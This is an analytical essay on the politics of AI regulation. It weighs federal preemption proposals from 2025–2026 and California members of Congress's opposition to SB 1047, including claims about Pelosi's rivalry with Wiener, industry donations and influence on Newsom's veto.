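Trump issued his order on December 11, a month after declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A president cannot override state law by executive order, so this one threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Lofgren responded the same day that "This executive order is not lawful" (Office of Zoe Lofgren, 2025, *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan*). She said that if Trump wanted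 to deal with contradictory state laws, he could work with both parties to "debate and pass a federal standard".

### The federal bills of 2026

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had signed Matsui's November letter, offered such a standard on June 4, 2026. They published their Great American AI Act as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would block for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not state laws on how people use them. Frazier had made roughly the same distinction.

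Unlike the moratorium, the draft would replace the state laws with federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. They would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The revenue threshold and the duty to publish a framework are close to SB 53's, so Congress would be adopting much of Wiener's second law while ending California's power to legislate on the subject.

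The draft would also preempt part of SB 942, the watermarking law Wiener cited to Lofgren in 2024, and a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Scott Peters joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft. Of the eight signers, he has acted most directly on the idea that frontier AI is a federal matter. Other Democrats were hostile to the draft. A House Democratic commission on AI, co-led by Lieu, said the same day that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026). ARI, which had asked the members in 2024 to lead on national legislation, called preemption a "generational mistake". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but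 thought that, as written, its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

The case for one national rule has become stronger since 2024, when SB 1047 would have been the first law of its kind, because states have since adopted different requirements. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident. New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A large company can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point, so these differences are more a nuisance than a barrier. They would matter more if states began to require incompatible tests of the same model. When Lieu described a case like that at the 2025 hearing, Richards,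 who opposed broad preemption, agreed that it would be "very challenging" for a company.

Lofgren has meanwhile worked on the scientific side of the problem. On June 25 the House Science Committee passed ten AI bills, which she described in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026). One would give a permanent legal basis to a federal center that measures the risks of advanced models. Another would have NIST keep a database of AI flaws, like the one it already keeps for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. These bills follow from her complaint in 2024 that nobody had adequate tests. As she described them, none would require a developer to test a model or keep a dangerous one off the market. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Zoe Lofgren, 2026), she said she hoped the House would take up the bills before the end of the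 Congress, and she did not mention preemption.

In September, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not act quickly. By early December Congress had still not passed a law setting safety duties for frontier developers.

### Whether the members were consistent

Khanna could support SB 53, a lighter law than SB 1047, without changing his mind. In 2024 he objected to the contents of SB 1047, said in the same statement that legislation was needed, and never argued that it had to come from Congress. His recent work on AI favors more local control. The Office of Ro Khanna's *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026) describes a resolution that would give communities more say over where companies build data centers.

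Pelosi could also oppose a strict state law and support a modest one without contradicting herself, but her statements about Congress are harder to reconcile. In August 2024 she described AI as "a central policy focus of the President and the Congress". In November 2025 she signed a letter saying that the federal government had yet to enact, "or even seriously discuss", a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability. If the letter was right, the work she pointed to in 2024 was a poor reason for California to wait.

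Lofgren's is the most difficult case, because she explicitly argued that California should defer to the federal government. But asking a state not to pass one bill is consistent with opposing a federal ban on nearly all state AI laws, which would have taken the decision away from the states. Circumstances had also changed since 2024, when she could point to a House task force, a well-regarded NIST and a president interested in AI safety.

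Yet she opposed preemption in 2025 because Congress had "nothing put together", and it had no frontier safety law in August 2024 either, when she asked California to defer to it. She expected Congress to pass one soon. Wiener told her at the time not to count on that, and so far he has been right.

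## Press reports of rivalry, money and influence

Some journalists and supporters of SB 1047 doubted that the members opposed it only for the reasons they gave. They suspected Pelosi of trying to hold back a rival to her daughter, and the Silicon Valley members of favoring an industry that had given them millions of dollars.

### The expected contest for Pelosi's seat

Press reports of a rivalry predate the members' dispute over the bill. On June 3, 2024, *Scott Wiener plays the long game* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), published in Politico, reported that Wiener was preparing to run for Pelosi's San Francisco seat whenever she retired. He had filled the local Democratic Party with allies and become a formidable fundraiser. But Pelosi had not said when she would leave, and her daughter Christine, a party organizer, was "likely to be waiting in the wings". Wiener said he would never run against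 Pelosi herself. Willie Brown, a former mayor who is close to her, thought it "very difficult for anybody to challenge the name Pelosi".

After Pelosi came out against the bill in August, other outlets also reported that Wiener might face Christine. They included KQED, in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, and Fortune, in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). Fortune cited Politico, and KQED credited Politico with reporting the story first, so the repetition adds little to the evidence.

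It was reasonable to expect the two to compete, but Pelosi denied that this was why she opposed the bill. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico on KQED's program Forum on August 29. She said the matter "has nothing to do with elections" and that she did not want California "going down a bad path on something this serious".

After the veto, Politico wrote more directly about Pelosi's motive. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), its reporters Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte wrote that people "widely" saw her intervention as an attempt to undercut Wiener, but did not say who these people were. A Politico newsletter (2024) on October 2 attributed the suspicion to "some Wiener backers", who saw a "proxy fight" for his coming contest with Christine. These backers had an obvious interest in that reading, and the newsletter did not quote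 anyone who had heard it from Pelosi or her staff. Christine had declined to say whether she was considering a run.

### How the contest turned out

Wiener entered the race on October 22, 2025, without waiting for Pelosi to say whether she would run again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prominent California Senator Makes Bid for Pelosi House Seat* (2025). She announced her retirement two weeks later. The Real Deal (2025) reported that Christine, whom many had considered the heir apparent, soon said she was not interested in the seat. She ran instead for Wiener's state Senate seat, which would fall vacant if he won (Nightingale, *Nancy Pelosi's daughter to run for Scott Wiener's California State Senate seat*), so the contest that Politico had anticipated never took place.

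Pelosi still backed Wiener's opponent, Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. She endorsed Chan, hosted major fundraisers for her and lent her a top adviser, according to The Daily Wire. Wiener complained to Politico that "Nancy has basically taken over Connie's campaign". He led by 57 percent to 43 in the first results on election night (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*). Chan conceded the next day, November 4, 2026, and Pelosi will leave the seat in January (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*).

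AI was an issue in the campaign. *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), published by his campaign, presented him as the first American legislator to "take on Big Tech and pass sweeping AI guardrails". That must refer to SB 53, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. His campaign also complained that Congress had done "absolutely nothing" to govern AI, much as Wiener had told Lofgren in 2024. Both candidates wanted to rein in AI, and their canvassers had to learn how to answer voters' questions about it, according to Pho's *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (2026).

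Money from the AI industry was also an issue, and it helped Wiener. In October, Public First Action, a group that favors AI safety rules and has received money from Anthropic, put another $3 million behind him, the local news site Mission Local reported (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). At a debate that month, Chan questioned his independence because of this support, and Wiener answered that he had regulated AI (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*).

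Two years earlier, Politico's newsletter had warned that angry venture capitalists might spend millions against him. It quoted a Meta manager who felt that "the entire tech community has turned against him". But the industry was divided. Fortune (2026), which traced AI companies' election spending to the fight over SB 1047, reported in June that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million.

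### Whether rivalry explains Pelosi's opposition

Rivalry over the seat could explain Pelosi's position but hardly anyone else's. Lofgren wrote to Wiener nine days before Pelosi's statement, and neither she nor the other signers had any evident stake in who would represent San Francisco. Pelosi could have asked them to act, but no account of the rivalry reports that she did.

The best evidence for the theory that Pelosi wanted to hurt Wiener is how unusual her intervention was. The American Prospect called it apparently her first opposition to a fellow Democrat's state bill in her decades in Congress, and she had appeared beside Wiener in 2018 to support his net neutrality bill. The change needs some explanation, but eight of her colleagues had also taken an unusual step the day before, and the bill concerned an industry centered on the Bay Area. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, whom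 KQED described as Wiener's longtime ally, also wrote that SB 1047 needed "more work", so a San Francisco Democrat could plainly have doubts about the bill without wanting to hurt him.

Opposing the bill was also an odd way to damage Wiener with voters. *Californians want controls on AI*, a Guardian commentary (Lovely, 2024), reports that six statewide polls found strong majorities for the bill. Groups sympathetic to it had commissioned or conducted those polls, but 62 percent still supported it in a September poll that one such group designed with an opponent. The California Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support after telling respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. The bill's defeat could still have hurt Wiener by denying him an achievement or driving away donors, so the polls weaken the theory but don't rule it out.

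Pelosi's hostility toward Wiener in 2026 has a cause that came after her opposition to SB 1047, so it doesn't confirm that rivalry motivated her in 2024. Wiener declared his candidacy fourteen months after her statement on the bill, before she had announced her retirement. C. W. Nevius, a San Francisco columnist, wrote in August 2026 that hardly anyone disputed that this had annoyed her, and a Hoover Institution commentary also named the early announcement as an offense. Nevius also suggested that Pelosi may have wanted to pass the seat to her daughter Christine. If so, she may have had a motive in 2024 as well. Christine's decision not to run doesn't settle this, because Wiener was already in the race by then.

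The colleagues' objections that Pelosi cited are enough to explain why she spoke against the bill. Rivalry may have made her more willing to do so, but nobody has produced testimony that she was thinking about the seat.

### Donations and shares

The financial explanation applies to more of the members. The best-known dollar figure comes from Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, who wrote in The Guardian that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had taken "more than $4m in political contributions from the industry".

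Lovely had explained the calculation in The American Prospect that August. He started with the twenty largest contributors over each member's career, as listed by OpenSecrets, which compiles campaign finance records. Leading AI companies and AI investors accounted for more than $2.7 million. Lovely added $1.5 million from software companies that belonged to industry groups opposed to the bill, for a total of $4.2 million. Google was by far the largest source, with nearly $1 million. The totals include donations from the companies' employees.

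The figure covers the three members' whole careers. Eshoo had been in Congress since 1993 and Lofgren since 1995, so much of the money may have had nothing to do with AI regulation. It made up nearly half of what the three had received from their top twenty contributors, but a much smaller share of everything they raised.

Politico (2024) noted on August 13 that Lofgren and Khanna had substantial ties to the technology industry. Anyone who represented these districts would probably receive donations from the industry. Federal law bars companies from giving their own funds to candidates, so OpenSecrets' company totals consist of donations from employees, owners and political action committees. When a Google engineer in Mountain View gives to the local representative, the donation appears under Google. The representative also hears constantly from technology companies, investors and engineers,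 because they are constituents and major employers, so the district can account for both the donations and the opinions.

The money may still have had an effect. Donors often get more of a politician's time, and a member who mostly hears one side may come to find it convincing. Lovely also reported that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, was the first to publish the joint letter, and that much of the letter's language echoed the industry's. That suggests contact between the members' offices and the bill's opponents, which is ordinary in a fight over legislation. To show that donations changed anyone's position, Lovely would have needed to compare the members he counted with similar members who received less. His count leaves out the five signers from outside Silicon Valley and the California Democrats who said nothing about the bill.

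Wiener's own career is a reason for caution about inferring politicians' motives from their donors. He wrote SB 1047 even though technology workers had given him money and votes for years and Ron Conway, a prominent investor who lobbied hard against the bill, had backed his earlier campaigns. Wiener later faced a similar suspicion himself when The Intercept (2026) pointed out that his opposition to two wealth taxes matched the priorities of top donors to a super PAC supporting him.

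Lovely also mentioned that Lofgren's daughter is a lawyer at Google, which opposed the bill. In 2021 a watchdog group asked Pelosi to negotiate Lofgren's recusal from antitrust work because of her daughter's job, and Eshoo and Khanna defended Lofgren. Neither of Lovely's articles quotes a reply from the three members about the donations or the family tie.

Pelosi's financial disclosure for 2023 listed between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In June and July 2024 her husband, Paul, bought Nvidia shares worth about $2.4 million and sold Microsoft shares worth about $2.1 million. A spokesperson told Lovely that Pelosi "does not own any stocks" and that she had no prior knowledge of the transactions or later involvement in them.

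The reply is a better defense against a charge of insider trading than against one of conflicting interests, since a wife can benefit from her husband's shares without choosing them. But the bill was unlikely to affect the price of these shares much, because the four companies earned most of their money from businesses it did not cover. Their interests also differed. Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position, and Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, which eventually wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

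Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* was less cautious than Lovely, calling the Democrats' motives "transparent". It relied on much the same evidence, plus Conway's closeness to Pelosi and Newsom. Conway may well have urged Pelosi to oppose the bill, but the commentary inferred his influence from their relationship.

### Whether the members swayed Newsom

White and Korte reported that Lofgren personally contacted state lawmakers before a key vote and urged them to reject the bill. The Legislature passed it anyway. Claims about influence on Newsom mostly concern Pelosi, whom White and Korte described as close to him. Her own statement did not ask for a veto, as CalMatters pointed out, but it linked to the letter from colleagues who did. She praised Newsom on X less than an hour after he vetoed the bill.

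Lovely wrote that "the death knell probably came from" Pelosi. He gave no source, and "probably" marks this as his own judgment. Neither he nor White and Korte reported a conversation between Pelosi and Newsom about the bill, or quoted anyone in the governor's office saying that her opinion mattered. Pelosi quickly praised the veto, but she would have welcomed it whether or not she had influenced it.

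Newsom had his own reasons, telling Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that September, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness." He had used a similar argument against other bills, including one to restrict self-driving trucks. California also depends heavily on income tax from wealthy technology workers and investors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought this and the organized local opposition made him unlikely to sign. Pluribus News reported that Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry coalition and wanted a veto, had predicted one because of Newsom's concern for the state economy. Catie Stewart, a former aide to Wiener, pointed to the risk of angering technology donors before a presidential campaign. Newsom's spokesperson, Bob Salladay, rejected the idea that the governor had to be either the industry's friend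 or its enemy.

All of these people except Newsom and his spokesperson were also giving opinions. But their explanations fit how Newsom had treated earlier technology bills, and White and Korte called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year".

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher Pelosi had recommended, to help lead the working group he announced with the veto. That could be a sign of Pelosi's influence, but Newsom had already met Li when she interviewed him on stage earlier in the year.

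Judging by his record, Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 even if the members had not opposed it. Their opposition more likely made it easier for him to reject his own party's bill, because he could point to prominent Democrats who had criticized it.
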